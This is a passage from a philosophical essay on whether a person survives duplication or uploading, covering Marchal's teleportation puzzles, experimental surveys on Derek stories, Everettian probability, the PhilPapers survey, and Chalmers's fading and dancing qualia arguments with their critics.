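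The traveller's predictions must also be plural. He knows that at least one of the people in the booth will see Washington and that not all of them will. His question "Will *I* see Washington?" fails because "I" does not refer to just one of them. So on Lewis's view there are two people in the booth, but neither has anything to be uncertain about.

### Would people say that Derek is in two places?

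These arguments mostly take for granted that one person cannot be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested whether non-philosophers agree. They recruited 656 US residents online for six experiments. Each participant read one story, set in the year 2450, about a man named Derek.

In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Derek used a teletransporter to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. The machine left nobody in his house on Earth, and a figure stepped out on each planet and hugged the woman there. In the control story, he visited only his wife, and his mother received a delivery. Of those who read the first story, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged both women. In the control group, 86 per cent said that he hugged his wife and somebody else hugged his mother. In the second experiment, surgeons replaced the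 teletransporter. They copied all of Derek's memories into both halves of his brain, then put each half into a new body.

The table gives the answers for the stories with two Dereks. In the last four stories, Derek goes to fetch belongings or children from both planets.

| Experiment | Participants, including controls | What the story tested | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places | Agreed it was the same person |
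|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Teletransporter | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 | 101 | Half a brain in each body | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 101 | Fetching clothes or children | 78% | 81% | not asked |
| 4 | 154 | A stay of a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | 100 | Weight gained or lost during the week | 77% | 88% | 78% |
| 6 | 100 | A shorter story with exact times | 70% | 79% | 88% |

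Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary judgements of identity do not follow a rule of one person in one place. Their first two experiments, which are the closest to Helsinki, gave less decisive results than the rest. Just over half of the participants placed Derek in both locations. In the brain story, average agreement that both women hugged the same person was 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5.

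The last four double stories end with a single man stepping out of the machine on Earth, holding the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other. That ending may have led participants to count one Derek on two planets. In an earlier example, Parfit imagines splitting his mind during a maths exam, trying two methods at once and then reuniting it. He thought it natural to say that only one person took the exam, partly because the mind was soon reunited. Marchal's two men stay separate, and they begin to have different thoughts and memories as soon as they open their doors. Weaver and Turri leave differences of that kind to future work.

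The experiments suggest that Clark's "the Helsinki man will see two cities" is less odd than it sounds. But nobody asked the participants what Derek, before he pressed the button, should have expected, so we can learn little about uncertainty from the results.

### Uncertainty in a branching universe

In *Probability in Everettian QM*, Meeker (2020) pointed the list to a discussion between David Albert and Sean Carroll about Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. It reminded him of Clark and Marchal because it used the same thought experiments. If every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, it is unclear what it could mean to say that one result has a probability of 1/2. Philosophers of physics call this the incoherence problem, and distinguish it from the quantitative problem of getting the right probabilities. Clark raises the incoherence problem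 for a copying machine.

Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, try to solve this problem by saying what ordinary sentences mean in a branching world. If two worlds merely diverged, matching up to a certain moment but having no part in common, there would be two travellers in two Helsinkis, and neither could tell which he was. Saunders and Wallace argue that, on one natural interpretation, speakers in a branching world also cannot say in advance which branch is theirs, and so are uncertain about the outcome.

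A similar interpretation would give Marchal his uncertainty, but it would have to answer Lewis's point that the two people in the booth share every thought. Tappenden (2010), in *Varieties of Divergence*, argues that overlapping persons cannot supply uncertainty before a measurement, although separate worlds could. Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that the solution fails if there is only one mental state before the branching. The alternative is that one physical state supports several mental states, exactly alike but distinct. In Helsinki, one ordinary brain would then hold two minds before anyone pressed the button, and their number would depend on how many booths were waiting, but weak computationalism gives no reason to believe this.

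Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, holds that an observer who is about to branch should feel that she knows exactly what will happen, including what will happen to her. On this view, the apparent probabilities are the degrees to which the observer cares about her various futures. Greaves holds that a person's ordinary reasons for caring about her one future are also reasons to care about all of her futures if she has several.

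Suppose the traveller has room in the booth for either a winter coat, which would help only in Moscow, or a pair of sunglasses, which would help only in Washington. If he thinks he has an even chance of arriving in each city, he will compare how much the coat would help in Moscow with how much the sunglasses would help in Washington. If he is certain that he has two futures and cares about them equally, he will make the same comparison and pack the same thing. Clark and Marchal could therefore make the same choice while disagreeing about whether the traveller is uncertain.

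Their disagreement matters more when Marchal derives physics from what observers should expect to see. Degrees of caring are not obviously a reason to expect anything. Greaves faces the same difficulty, because physicists believe quantum mechanics on the basis of results that it made probable. She argues that her principle can still support the theory, given a plausible account of evidence that she admits is not self-evident. If Clark is right, Marchal needs something similar.

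### Is the chance of Sydney 1/4 or 1/3?

Marchal once set the list a holiday exercise. The traveller goes through the usual duplication, and the man who arrives in Moscow then goes through a second one, which sends copies to Sydney and Beijing. What probability should the traveller in Helsinki assign to reaching Sydney?

One way to calculate the chance of ending up in Sydney is to multiply. The chance of Moscow is 1/2, and the chance of Sydney for a man in Moscow is 1/2, so the chance of Sydney is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The other way is to count the men at the end. There are three, in Washington, Sydney and Beijing, so the chance of each city is 1/3.

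In the first calculation, copying the man in Moscow later does not affect the chance of arriving there. The second counts all the men who exist at the end equally, however they got there. Two of the three men have passed through Moscow, so the chance of Moscow rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the staff there made 99 copies of him, it would be 99/100. A traveller could then make himself almost certain of avoiding Washington by arranging to be copied many times after he arrived in Moscow.

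Elga's principle favours 1/4 in the case as Marchal describes it. After the first duplication, there are only two men behind closed doors, and each should give Moscow a probability of 1/2. If the traveller's expectations in Helsinki should match theirs, he has to multiply 1/2 by 1/2. But if the staff in Moscow forward the scan to Sydney and Beijing without rebuilding him, three men wake up in identical booths, and each should give every city a probability of 1/3. A single second awake in Moscow would therefore raise the chance of Washington from 1/3 to 1/2.

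The frequencies in the travellers' diaries support a chance of 1/3 for Sydney. Suppose all three men return to Helsinki and repeat the whole trip until each diary records ten final destinations. There are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, diaries, and on average they record Sydney 3⅓ times. A traveller who put the chance at 1/4 would have expected 2½. He can defend his figure only by giving the diaries unequal weights, with each arrival in Washington counting twice as much as one in Sydney. In the simple duplication, the symmetry argument and the count of diaries both give 1/2, so Marchal could use either. Here the two methods give different answers, so he has to choose between multiplying the chances at each step and counting diaries at the end.

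Kellett rejected both answers. He said that the man who sets out from Helsinki is certain to reach Sydney, because one of the men he becomes will be there. If the original does not survive, he said, the chance is instead zero. Kellett thought that any figure in between assumed a "true" traveller, a sort of soul that ends up by chance in just one of the cities. Marchal challenged him to convince the man in Beijing that he should have been certain of reaching Sydney.

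Kellett's charge is fair against a traveller who thinks he will really go to one city while a mere copy goes to the other. It does not apply to the men behind the closed doors, who can be unsure where they are without having souls. Kellett took Marchal to prefer 1/3, but Marchal's reply requires only that the chance of Sydney be less than 1. An answer of 1/3 would fit what Marchal accepts about the delayed journey, where rebuilding a man in Moscow a year later changes the chance of Washington.

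Kellett also described a quantum version. A magnet splits a beam of suitably prepared atoms into "up" and "down", and a second magnet splits the "up" atoms into "left" and "right". In the laboratory about half of the atoms end up "down" and about a quarter in each of the other two groups. Treating the three outcomes as equally likely would therefore be wrong in quantum mechanics, which assigns each outcome a weight. A copying machine assigns no such weights, so the traveller cannot use this experiment to work out what to expect.

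### Which of these problems belong to computationalism?

Most of these difficulties arise for any theory on which one person can continue as two. Derek's case, in which surgeons divide his brain between two bodies, involves no computer. A physicalist who refuses a digital brain, but thinks she would survive as an atom-for-atom copy made of flesh, has to answer both Clark and Kellett. As Pruss notes, theories that tie a person to a particular body or brain avoid the difficulties, because on those theories no copy is the original.

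A computationalist can less easily dismiss duplication cases as fantasy, because engineers who can send a scan to one address can also send it to two.

Treating a person as copyable information also raises a puzzle, which Pruss illustrates with an imagined machine called the Combiner. It reads two brains bit by bit, destroying them as it goes, and writes the result into a third. If the two bits match, it writes that bit, and if they differ, it reads a switch that determines which brain to copy from. According to a typical theory of psychological continuity, the position of the switch determines who survives. Now suppose that the brains belong to the two men in Washington and Moscow before they open their doors, and that they still match in every bit, so the machine never reads the switch. Pruss finds it absurd that an unread switch could determine who wakes up, and he concludes that such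 theories are false. A computationalist can avoid this conclusion by saying, with Parfit, that both men survive as the one who wakes up. Pruss objects that the survivor's memories would depend on only one of the two brains, so his resemblance to the other man would be a coincidence.

Kellett's objection matters for weak computationalism because Marchal defines it in terms of survival. If surviving means being the same person as somebody later, the traveller cannot survive as both men. A defender can use a weaker sense of "survive", as Parfit does, say that two people were already in the booth, as Lewis does, or add that a correct replacement preserves a person only if there is no other replacement. The last answer contradicts Marchal's claim that distant events cannot affect survival.

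Clark's objection does not count against weak computationalism. He accepts that both men are conscious, and by his own definition both are the Helsinki man. Someone can agree with all of this, say yes to the doctor and step into the scanner without believing in first-person indeterminacy.

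## Would surviving the journey show that the mind is a computation?

Suppose that the machines work. The traveller steps out of the booth in Washington, remembers pressing the button in Helsinki, and finds that he still dislikes his brother-in-law. Only a radio signal crossed the Atlantic, so it is tempting to conclude that he was information all along. The argument goes like this:

1. I would survive if a machine rebuilt me from a description of my body.
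2. A description is information.
3. So I am information, or a computation.

Surviving the journey would not show that the mind is a computation. Suppose a hospital scans and destroys a patient's kidney in Helsinki, and a machine in Washington builds a new one from the scan. The new kidney filters blood as well as the old one did. The scan specified where to put the molecules, but it never filtered any blood, and nobody would conclude that filtering blood is a kind of information. To conclude that the mind is a computation, we would need to know that a brain's work, unlike a kidney's, consists of computing.

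The journey with a one-year delay raises a further problem for the view that the traveller is the description. The description is complete throughout that year, but the traveller experiences nothing while it is in storage. A defender of the argument can reply that the traveller is the process that starts when the machine rebuilds him. That is more plausible, but this process is the activity of a human brain, and the argument gives no reason to think that its mental part is a computation.

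A scan records at most the state of the traveller's body at one moment. In the booth, the machine assembles real molecules, and the laws of physics determine how their state changes from then on. A computer loaded with the same scan would have to calculate every step. If the traveller survived, we would know that a finite description can capture enough of a person's state to rebuild him, but not whether a computer can calculate how that state changes, or whether a computer that did so would have a mind.

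Marchal assumes computationalism when he says that the scan describes the state of a Turing machine. Without that assumption, the scan could equally be a set of instructions for building living tissue. In his 2004 version of the story, the receiving machine uses "ambient organic material", so the traveller walks out with a brain made of living cells. Someone who thinks that only living brains are conscious can therefore accept all five journeys.

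She has to object to Marchal's next step, in which a computer emulates the traveller and enough of Washington or Moscow that he notices nothing odd for a while. As Marchal says, this follows directly from his assumption that a substitution level exists, but not from anything that happened on the earlier journeys.

### Four ways to rebuild a person

Varying what the machine builds makes the difference between copying and computing easier to see. The table compares weak computationalism with three other views. On the implementation-dependent view, consciousness depends on a system's physical features beyond the computation it runs. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. On the soul view, a person goes wherever her immaterial soul goes.

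In every case the machine destroys the original and builds one successor. "Survives" means that somebody conscious wakes up and is the traveller. The implementation-dependent view is only about consciousness, so the table adds the assumption that a person continues as whoever is conscious and inherits her memories and character.

| What the machine builds | Weak computationalism | Implementation-dependent view | Animalism | Soul view |
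|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same atoms, put back in place | Survives | Survives | Disputed | Depends on the soul |
| New atoms of the same kind | Survives | Survives | Dies, and a new animal wakes up | Depends on the soul |
| A brain of silicon neurons | Survives, if they copy enough detail | Dies, if consciousness needs living tissue | Dies | Depends on the soul |
| A simulation on an ordinary computer | Survives, if it is detailed enough | Dies, if the computer lacks the required features | Dies | Depends on the soul |

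Animalists can disagree about the case that reuses the same atoms, because it is unclear whether an organism can come back after being taken apart, as a watch can. The case with new atoms is the first that clearly separates animalism from the two views to its left. The case with silicon neurons is the first that may separate weak computationalism from the implementation-dependent view. It may not separate them, because a physicalist might think that what matters is how the parts of a brain physically act on one another, and silicon parts could perhaps act on one another in the same way. The ordinary computer separates the two views more clearly, since its circuits store and update numbers that stand for neurons but are not arranged or connected as neurons are.

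In the Helsinki duplication, the machines use new atoms of the same kind. If we could somehow establish that the traveller survived, we would refute animalism, but we still wouldn't know whether weak computationalism or the implementation-dependent view is right.

None of the four cases reliably separates the soul view from the others, because the stories leave out where the soul goes. Someone who believes that a soul attaches itself to anything running the right program would agree with the computationalist about every row of the table. Pruss holds in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* that there must be an answer to whether an earlier and a later person are the same, though we may be unable to know it. His reason is that a person is responsible in the first-person way only for what she herself thought or did. If he is right, there is a fact about whether the man in Washington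 owes the traveller's debts, but perhaps no court could discover it.

### What the traveller can tell us

Asking the person wouldn't show whether he survived the last case in the table. Suppose a hospital tries it, and a voice from the loudspeaker says, "It worked, I'm still me." As with the doctor's digital brain, an accurate simulation would produce these words whether or not it had any experience.

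Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change probabilities, makes the point exact. The odds after hearing the report are the odds before, multiplied by

P(report | his mind is preserved) / P(report | there is no experience).

For an accurate simulation, both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is also about 1. A doctor who put the odds of survival at one to three before the operation should still do so afterwards, however many patients sound cheerful. Babble from the loudspeaker would be more informative, because it would show that the simulation was too coarse or had the wrong rules, or perhaps that no computer can simulate a brain. The operation can therefore test whether a computer can simulate a person, but not whether the simulation is conscious.

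The traveller's own experience would not show him that the mind is a computation. If he is conscious after the journey, he knows that somebody is conscious. But in the Helsinki case he can conclude from this only that a brain newly built from organic matter can be conscious, which people who think consciousness requires living tissue already accept.

If he were a simulation, his own experience would prove that a program can be conscious. But he could draw that conclusion only if he knew he was a program, and in Marchal's emulated journeys he cannot tell this from the inside. The engineers could tell him, and if he trusted them, he could combine what they said with his knowledge that he is conscious. The engineers do not know that he is conscious, and they would only see text on a screen, which they expected whether or not he was. Even then, he could not tell by introspection whether he was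 the traveller or a new man with the traveller's memories.

This is a problem for Marchal's 2004 definition of the substitution level, which requires that the patient not be aware of any change in her experience. If being aware of a change means being able to judge and report it, this condition adds almost nothing, because a replacement that functions correctly makes the same judgements the brain would have made, including the judgement that nothing has changed. A physicalist who thinks the operation kills the patient could agree that it meets the condition.

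If being aware means having an experience, a device with no experience also meets the condition, because it is not aware of anything. Marchal's 2000 wording excludes such a device by requiring the patient to survive, but no diary could confirm that she did.

### Why Marchal thinks that no experiment could prove it

Marchal can accept that the Helsinki case presupposes computationalism. He says at the start of his 2004 paper that he will argue neither for nor against the idea that we are machines, but will take it as a working hypothesis and look for its consequences. He thinks these might contradict one another, which would refute the hypothesis, though he warns readers not to mistake weirdness for contradiction.

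Marchal drew his conclusion that no such journey could prove computationalism from the case in which the original stays alive. In the posting of 2000, he asks the reader to prove, as an exercise, that if people can be duplicated, computationalism is unprovable. His hint is to add a delay to that case and apply it to someone who is not a computationalist. He does not give the solution there, but one can fill it in as follows.

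Vera thinks any copy of her would be somebody else, or nobody. She writes in her diary, "I will stay in Helsinki." A machine there then scans her without harming her and sends the scan to Washington, where the staff store it. Vera lives in Helsinki for another year and sees no reason to doubt her prediction. Then the staff build a woman from the scan. This woman remembers writing the prediction a moment ago, but she sees Washington through the door, decides she was wrong about copies, and telephones Helsinki to say she has survived.

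This does not persuade Vera. She expected the machine to produce a woman who would say exactly this, and she knows that the woman's memories of their childhood came from the scan. Everything both women can observe fits Vera's view as well as Marchal's. If the woman in Washington has any further evidence, it is her own experience, which Vera cannot observe.

Suppose the machine had destroyed Vera's body in Helsinki. We could then interview only the woman in Washington, who has changed her mind. The experiment would seem to have convinced a sceptic, but only because we could no longer interview the woman in Helsinki.

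No such journey proves computationalism, whether it is true or false. If it is false, nobody can prove it. If it is true, copying people is possible in principle, so any journey that seems to prove it could be repeated in a way that leaves someone like Vera behind, unconvinced and with no new evidence against her view.

Marchal makes the broader claim that no proof of the hypothesis can exist. The story of Vera does not show this, because it deals only with experiments whose results are people's reports. It leaves open whether a philosophical argument could convince Vera before anyone scans her.

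The unprovability does not help Marchal's opponents much either. Vera cannot prove to the woman in Washington that she is a stranger. Nor can Vera prove by experiment that she is the woman who went to sleep in her bed last night, rather than a new one who woke up with the same memories. Few people worry about this, and a computationalist might ask why he should have to meet a higher standard.

### Ruling out souls

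Some people come to computationalism by elimination. They reject souls, conclude that the brain produces the mind, and infer that a good enough copy of the brain's workings would be the same mind. Members of LessWrong, an internet forum where many people take mind uploading seriously, have debated the last step. The post *what are the actual arguments in favor of computationalism* says that members have often argued for physicalism and against souls, but never properly argued for computationalism.

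The post quotes a commenter called TAG, who distinguishes two claims. One is that performing a certain class of computations is enough to be conscious. The other is that performing one specific computation is enough to be a particular conscious individual. TAG argues that naturalism and reductionism, the general outlook that leads people to reject souls, do not prove either claim.

Refuting souls does not prove computationalism, since the implementation-dependent view also has no room for souls. It does make computationalism more probable, though some people on the forum deny this. Suppose that someone gives souls a probability of 40 per cent, and computationalism and non-computational physicalism 30 per cent each. If she then rules out souls and learns nothing else, the other two views rise to 50 per cent each. Computationalism is now more probable than it was, but still no more probable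 than non-computational physicalism. The post's author concedes in the discussion that arguments against souls give computationalism some indirect support of this kind.

The author also claims that computationalism fits poorly with physicalism, because a physicalist should care about what is physically there and a computational model leaves most of it out. For example, copying a brain's wiring into a computer leaves out nearly all of the brain's chemistry. One commenter replied that computationalists need not stop at the wiring, and that if molecules matter to the mind, the simulation has to include them.

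This is a good answer for weak computationalism, which does not name a level. The post's author was willing to accept a version on which the computation includes everything physically there, but this concedes too much. A simulation can represent every molecule in a brain without containing any of them, so someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the brain's physical features can still object to the most detailed simulation possible.

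Other commenters turned to quantum mechanics. One was convinced by calculations suggesting that delicate quantum states in the warm brain break down too quickly to play a part in thinking. This commenter concluded that an ordinary copying machine would preserve a person, and that uploading into some kind of machine was probably possible too. But the commenter left open whether emulation on just any hardware would preserve someone's identity, even if the behaviour was the same. The physics helps answer whether a machine could copy or simulate a brain, but it doesn't settle whether identity depends on the hardware.

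The most interesting reply starts from what people say about their own minds. When someone truthfully says that she sees her watch, the watch is among the causes of her words. Suppose you tell her that her consciousness is a yellow substance that smells of bananas, and she says it isn't. If she knows this by introspection, her consciousness must be among the causes of her answer. But she would give the same answer if her body were a tenth of a degree colder or she were hanging upside down. Such changes barely affect how her brain processes signals, so that processing should explain her answer. If consciousness is part of that explanation, it seems to be one of the features a good simulation would reproduce.

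The commenter who made this argument admits that it does not establish computationalism. It shows at most that consciousness in a brain is closely tied to signal processing. An opponent can say that the same physical process in the brain both computes the woman's answer and is her experience, whereas a process in a computer only computes the answer. On this view, her consciousness causes her words, and the words also have a computational explanation.

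This opponent has to accept that a simulation of the woman would reject the banana theory with as much conviction as she does, even though it would have no consciousness to be right about. This is awkward, because the simulation's words would have the same computational explanation as hers and would be true only by luck. But it is not a contradiction. To rule it out, the computationalist needs a further argument that changing the material could not remove the experience.

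One can also accept TAG's claim about consciousness without the claim about individuals. As another commenter pointed out, someone might think that the right program is always conscious but that there is no fact about whether it is the same person as before. She would expect a conscious man to emerge in Washington, or inside the computer, but would think the question of whether he is the traveller has no answer.

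### What philosophers say about copying and uploading

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey covered both kinds of case. Its organisers invited 7,685 professional philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. One question was about a teletransporter that uses new matter, and another was about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. The table shows the proportions who accepted or leaned towards each answer, leaving out people who skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it.

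| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter with new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

More philosophers reject the traveller's survival than accept it, even when he arrives with a biological body. Those who reject it also reject the first premise of the argument from the journey. When the successor is digital, the proportion who choose survival falls by about 8 percentage points and the proportion who choose death rises by 14. We would expect this if some philosophers think that copying would preserve them but computation would not.

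The survey asked everyone about the teletransporter, but it asked only a random sixth of participants, plus those who volunteered for extra questions, about uploading. The volunteers do not explain the gap. If we keep only the random sixth for uploading and include people who skipped the question in both totals, 24.7 per cent chose survival and 51.7 per cent chose death for uploading, compared with 31.1 and 35.4 per cent for the teletransporter.

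Respondents who chose survival in one case also tended to choose it in the other. Among the 806 in the comparison, the correlation was 0.65, one of the strongest between any two answers in the survey. A general view about whether a person can outlive her original body probably explains much of this. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, so a philosopher who answered "death" to uploading may have held the implementation-dependent view, that the emulation would have no experience, or may have thought that it would be conscious but somebody else.

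About 52 per cent of respondents favoured physicalism about the mind, roughly twice as many as thought they would survive uploading. Allowing for the different samples, nearly half of the physicalists would be unwilling to say that a digital emulation would preserve them, even if everyone who chose survival was a physicalist.

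## What arguments lead from a copied brain to a conscious program?

The traveller who walks out of the booth in Washington has a brain of living cells, so his survival could not show that a program can be conscious. Computationalists usually argue for conscious programs by starting from the laws of physics, or from what would happen if surgeons replaced a brain piece by piece.

### Simulated storms and calculated routes

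Mark O'Brien, whose case for computationalism the blog Conscious Entities sets out and criticises, imagines a computer that simulates a room with a woman in it, down to the electrons. We can watch her on a screen and perhaps talk to her. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everything in the world, including the mind, consists of physical processes.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as we like.
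3. So a computer could simulate a whole person, who would behave just as a real one does.
4. Anyone who behaves as we do, because of processes that correspond to ours, has a mind as we do.
5. So a program can have a mind.

O'Brien is sure that nobody will ever build such a simulation. He claims only that it is possible in principle, which is all weak computationalism requires.

Church's thesis does not support premise 2, and Pigliucci (2013) asks computationalists to stop citing it as if it settled the matter. That support has to come from physics. Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that the basic laws of physics seem to be computable, so a computer can simulate the processes inside neurons, and therefore the whole brain. Penrose's theory would make gravitation an exception, but Chalmers finds no evidence for this in current physics.

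A digital simulation also has to round off continuous quantities such as voltages, and in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error can grow until it changes the system's behavior. Chalmers replies that random noise in the brain swamps the tenth decimal place of any voltage, so a working mind is unlikely to depend on it. The simulation may not say what the woman would have said on a particular afternoon, but it will say something she might have said if the noise in her brain had been slightly different. This seems good enough for a patient considering a digital brain, since she doesn't think her survival depends on the exact noise in her brain tomorrow.

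The best-known objection is to premise 4. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so critics see no reason why a simulated brain would feel anything. O'Brien replies that simulation works differently for abstract things. The blog illustrates this with a trip to Paris. If a computer simulates the flight, we are still at our desks afterwards. But if it calculates a route to Paris, that is the route we would take if we really went, so it makes no sense to call the route simulated. Minds may be like routes in this respect.

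The author agrees that consciousness seems closer to information than to rain, but thinks O'Brien's argument assumes too much. A simulation reproduces only some features of a thing. Simulating the flight to Paris can help us find the route, but it doesn't take us there. We don't know which features are relevant to consciousness, so we can't tell whether the computer has reproduced them. O'Brien answers that his point about abstract things was meant to show only that consciousness *might* not depend on anything physical in particular. He adds that his simulation leaves nothing out, because it represents everything in the room. But a good enough storm simulation also represents every raindrop, and it still doesn't make anything wet.

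O'Brien has a separate argument for premise 4. Suppose that a robot behaves much as he does, but a sceptic refuses to say it has beliefs and calls whatever it has "beliefs*" instead. O'Brien finds no important difference between the two, so he thinks it simplest to treat them as the same. The argument is more convincing for beliefs than for pains, because a belief that fails to do what beliefs do is hardly a belief, while a sceptic about simulated pain thinks that something could do everything a pain does without hurting.

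Chalmers offers a way to decide whether a property is like a storm or like a route. He calls a property an "organisational invariant" if it always survives a change in what a system's parts are made of, as long as the parts still affect one another in the same pattern. Digestion is not an organisational invariant, because if we gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, it would sooner or later stop breaking down food. Flying isn't one either, because a plane on the ground can have all the same internal workings as a plane in the air. Addition is one. O'Brien mentions a computer built from dominoes that adds 1 and 3 by the same logical steps as an electronic circuit, and both get 4.

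To know whether the simulated woman feels anything, then, we would need to know whether experience survives a change of material. Asking her would not tell us, because she would say that she feels things in either case. Chalmers tries to settle the question by considering the stages between the original material and the new one.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that they depend only on a system's functional organisation. A description of this organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the current states of all the parts and on inputs from outside. It leaves out what the parts are made of. The description must be detailed enough to fix how the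 system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks that for a brain, describing it at the level of neurons is probably enough.

He argues by assuming the opposite and deriving something implausible:

1. Suppose that Robot has the same functional organisation as a conscious man, with silicon chips in place of neurons, and that Robot has no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the man into Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and his functional organisation would stay the same throughout.
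3. Somewhere along the way, his experience would either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It would not vanish suddenly, because one neuron cannot make so much difference.
5. It would not fade, because a rational and conscious man would then be completely wrong about his own experience.
6. So Robot is conscious after all.

The first chip needs converters to turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and to turn its output back. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. Once chips have replaced all the neurons, converters remain only where the chips connect to the rest of the body.

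In support of premise 4, Chalmers points out that if the man's experience vanished suddenly, surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping a single neuron with its chip. In every known fundamental law, a small enough change in one quantity produces only a small change in another. Any particular point for experience to vanish, such as 50 per cent silicon, would also be arbitrary.

For premise 5 he describes Joe, a man about halfway through the series who is watching a basketball game. If qualia fade, Joe sees tepid pink where he once saw bright red, and hears a distant rumble where he once heard a roaring crowd. But he has the same functional organisation as before, so he raves about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He also judges that his experience is vivid, at least if judgement is functional. He reasons as well as ever, yet he can do nothing to correct his mistake. When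 experience fades in ordinary life, such as when we fall asleep, our abilities fade with it.

In Searle's version of the operation, the patient realises to his horror that he is going blind, and then hears his own voice say that it sees a red object. Chalmers thinks this is impossible unless beliefs are entirely independent of the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported the thought that it was a nice game, and Searle would hardly say that the chips support the patient's horror.

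The fading qualia argument leaves open the possibility that Robot is conscious but sees blue where the man sees red. Chalmers addresses this with another thought experiment, which he calls "dancing qualia". He divides the series from the man to Robot into ten equal stages. If the experience changes from red to blue over the whole series, at least one stage must make a difference large enough to notice. Chalmers then imagines building the silicon circuit for that stage, installing it in the man's head next to the neurons it would replace, and adding a switch between the two. Flipping the switch makes the apple on the man's desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it back makes it look red again. But the two circuits do the same job, so he never notices the change, even while staring at the apple.

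Chalmers adds that if replacing neurons with silicon could change our experience of colour without changing function, the same may be happening to us now. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job.

He keeps the replaced circuit to about a tenth of the brain because he worries about personal identity. If the switch replaced half of the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument also allows small exceptions. For example, red might become a very slightly darker red, since each of the ten steps would then be too small to see.

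Surgeons could in principle perform these operations, but Chalmers says there would be no point, because we already know the patient will report no change. As with the voice from the loudspeaker, we expect this report whether or not his experience changes, so the report isn't evidence either way. The argument rests on how implausible Joe's mistake is, and Chalmers doesn't present it as a proof.

### Could Joe be so wrong?

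Chalmers's opponents have mostly attacked the premise that a rational subject could not be so badly mistaken. Schwitzgebel says Chalmers has an "audience problem". *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* explains that Chalmers is addressing people who don't believe Robot when it says it is conscious. If they think a silicon system can sincerely report experiences it doesn't have, they have no reason to trust the reports of a man who is half silicon.

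Chalmers can reply that Joe is conscious, while on the sceptic's view Robot is not, so there is nobody in Robot to be wrong. But our evidence that conscious people are usually right about their own experience comes entirely from people with ordinary brains. The sceptic doubts that this still holds after surgeons have replaced half of the brain with chips.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the switch left the signals reaching the front of the brain exactly the same. A commenter on the post sides with Chalmers and points out that Chalmers never claimed dancing qualia are contradictory. Chalmers does grant that they are logically possible, but Schwitzgebel argues that they are not even very surprising, given how introspection would have to work.

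The philosopher Ned Block objects to Chalmers's statement that Joe has no functional disorder. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Block thinks that if Joe's experiences have faded, his introspection is failing badly, and it is natural to call this a disorder. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because his functional organisation is the same as before. This assumes that functional organisation determines whether introspection is working, which nobody who believes in fading qualia would accept.

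Some people do make mistakes on this scale. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational, whereas Joe is sensible in every conversation. This difference is real but doesn't answer Block, because Joe would seem sensible in conversation however faint his experience was. Mogensen thinks Block has found a gap in the argument, but he finds Joe's case so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone could close the gap.

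Mogensen's own answer avoids saying that Joe is wrong. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue, but there is never a bronze statue of somebody else. Similarly, Joe never has a pale pink experience. For a while it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience or none at all, and later he definitely has none, so he is never both definitely conscious and wrong about what he is experiencing.

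Accepting this means believing in borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to imagine. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, so unless everything is conscious or nothing is, there were probably borderline cases along the way. One also has to deny that the parts of an experience can exist on their own. Otherwise surgeons could replace just the neurons for vision and leave the patient blind, unaware of it and otherwise fully conscious, which is the kind of mistake Mogensen wanted to avoid.

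His answer shows that someone who already thinks consciousness requires a biological brain can accept the replacement story without absurdity, but it gives nobody else a reason to hold that belief. Chalmers's argument still has some force for a reader with no prior view, who must weigh the oddness of Joe against the oddness of borderline consciousness.

### A chip that does everything a neuron does

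In premise 2, Chalmers assumes that a chip could do a neuron's job. Euan McLean doubts this in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*. Neurons communicate with chemicals as well as electrical pulses, and it may matter exactly where on a neuron's surface each molecule arrives. If so, the chip would need detectors for every kind of neurotransmitter at every point on its surface. It would have to work out their effects as quickly as a neuron does and still fit between the neighbouring cells. It would also have to make neurotransmitters to send on, which requires raw materials, so it should recycle the molecules that arrive. McLean says that an engineer who met all these requirements would more or less be building a neuron.

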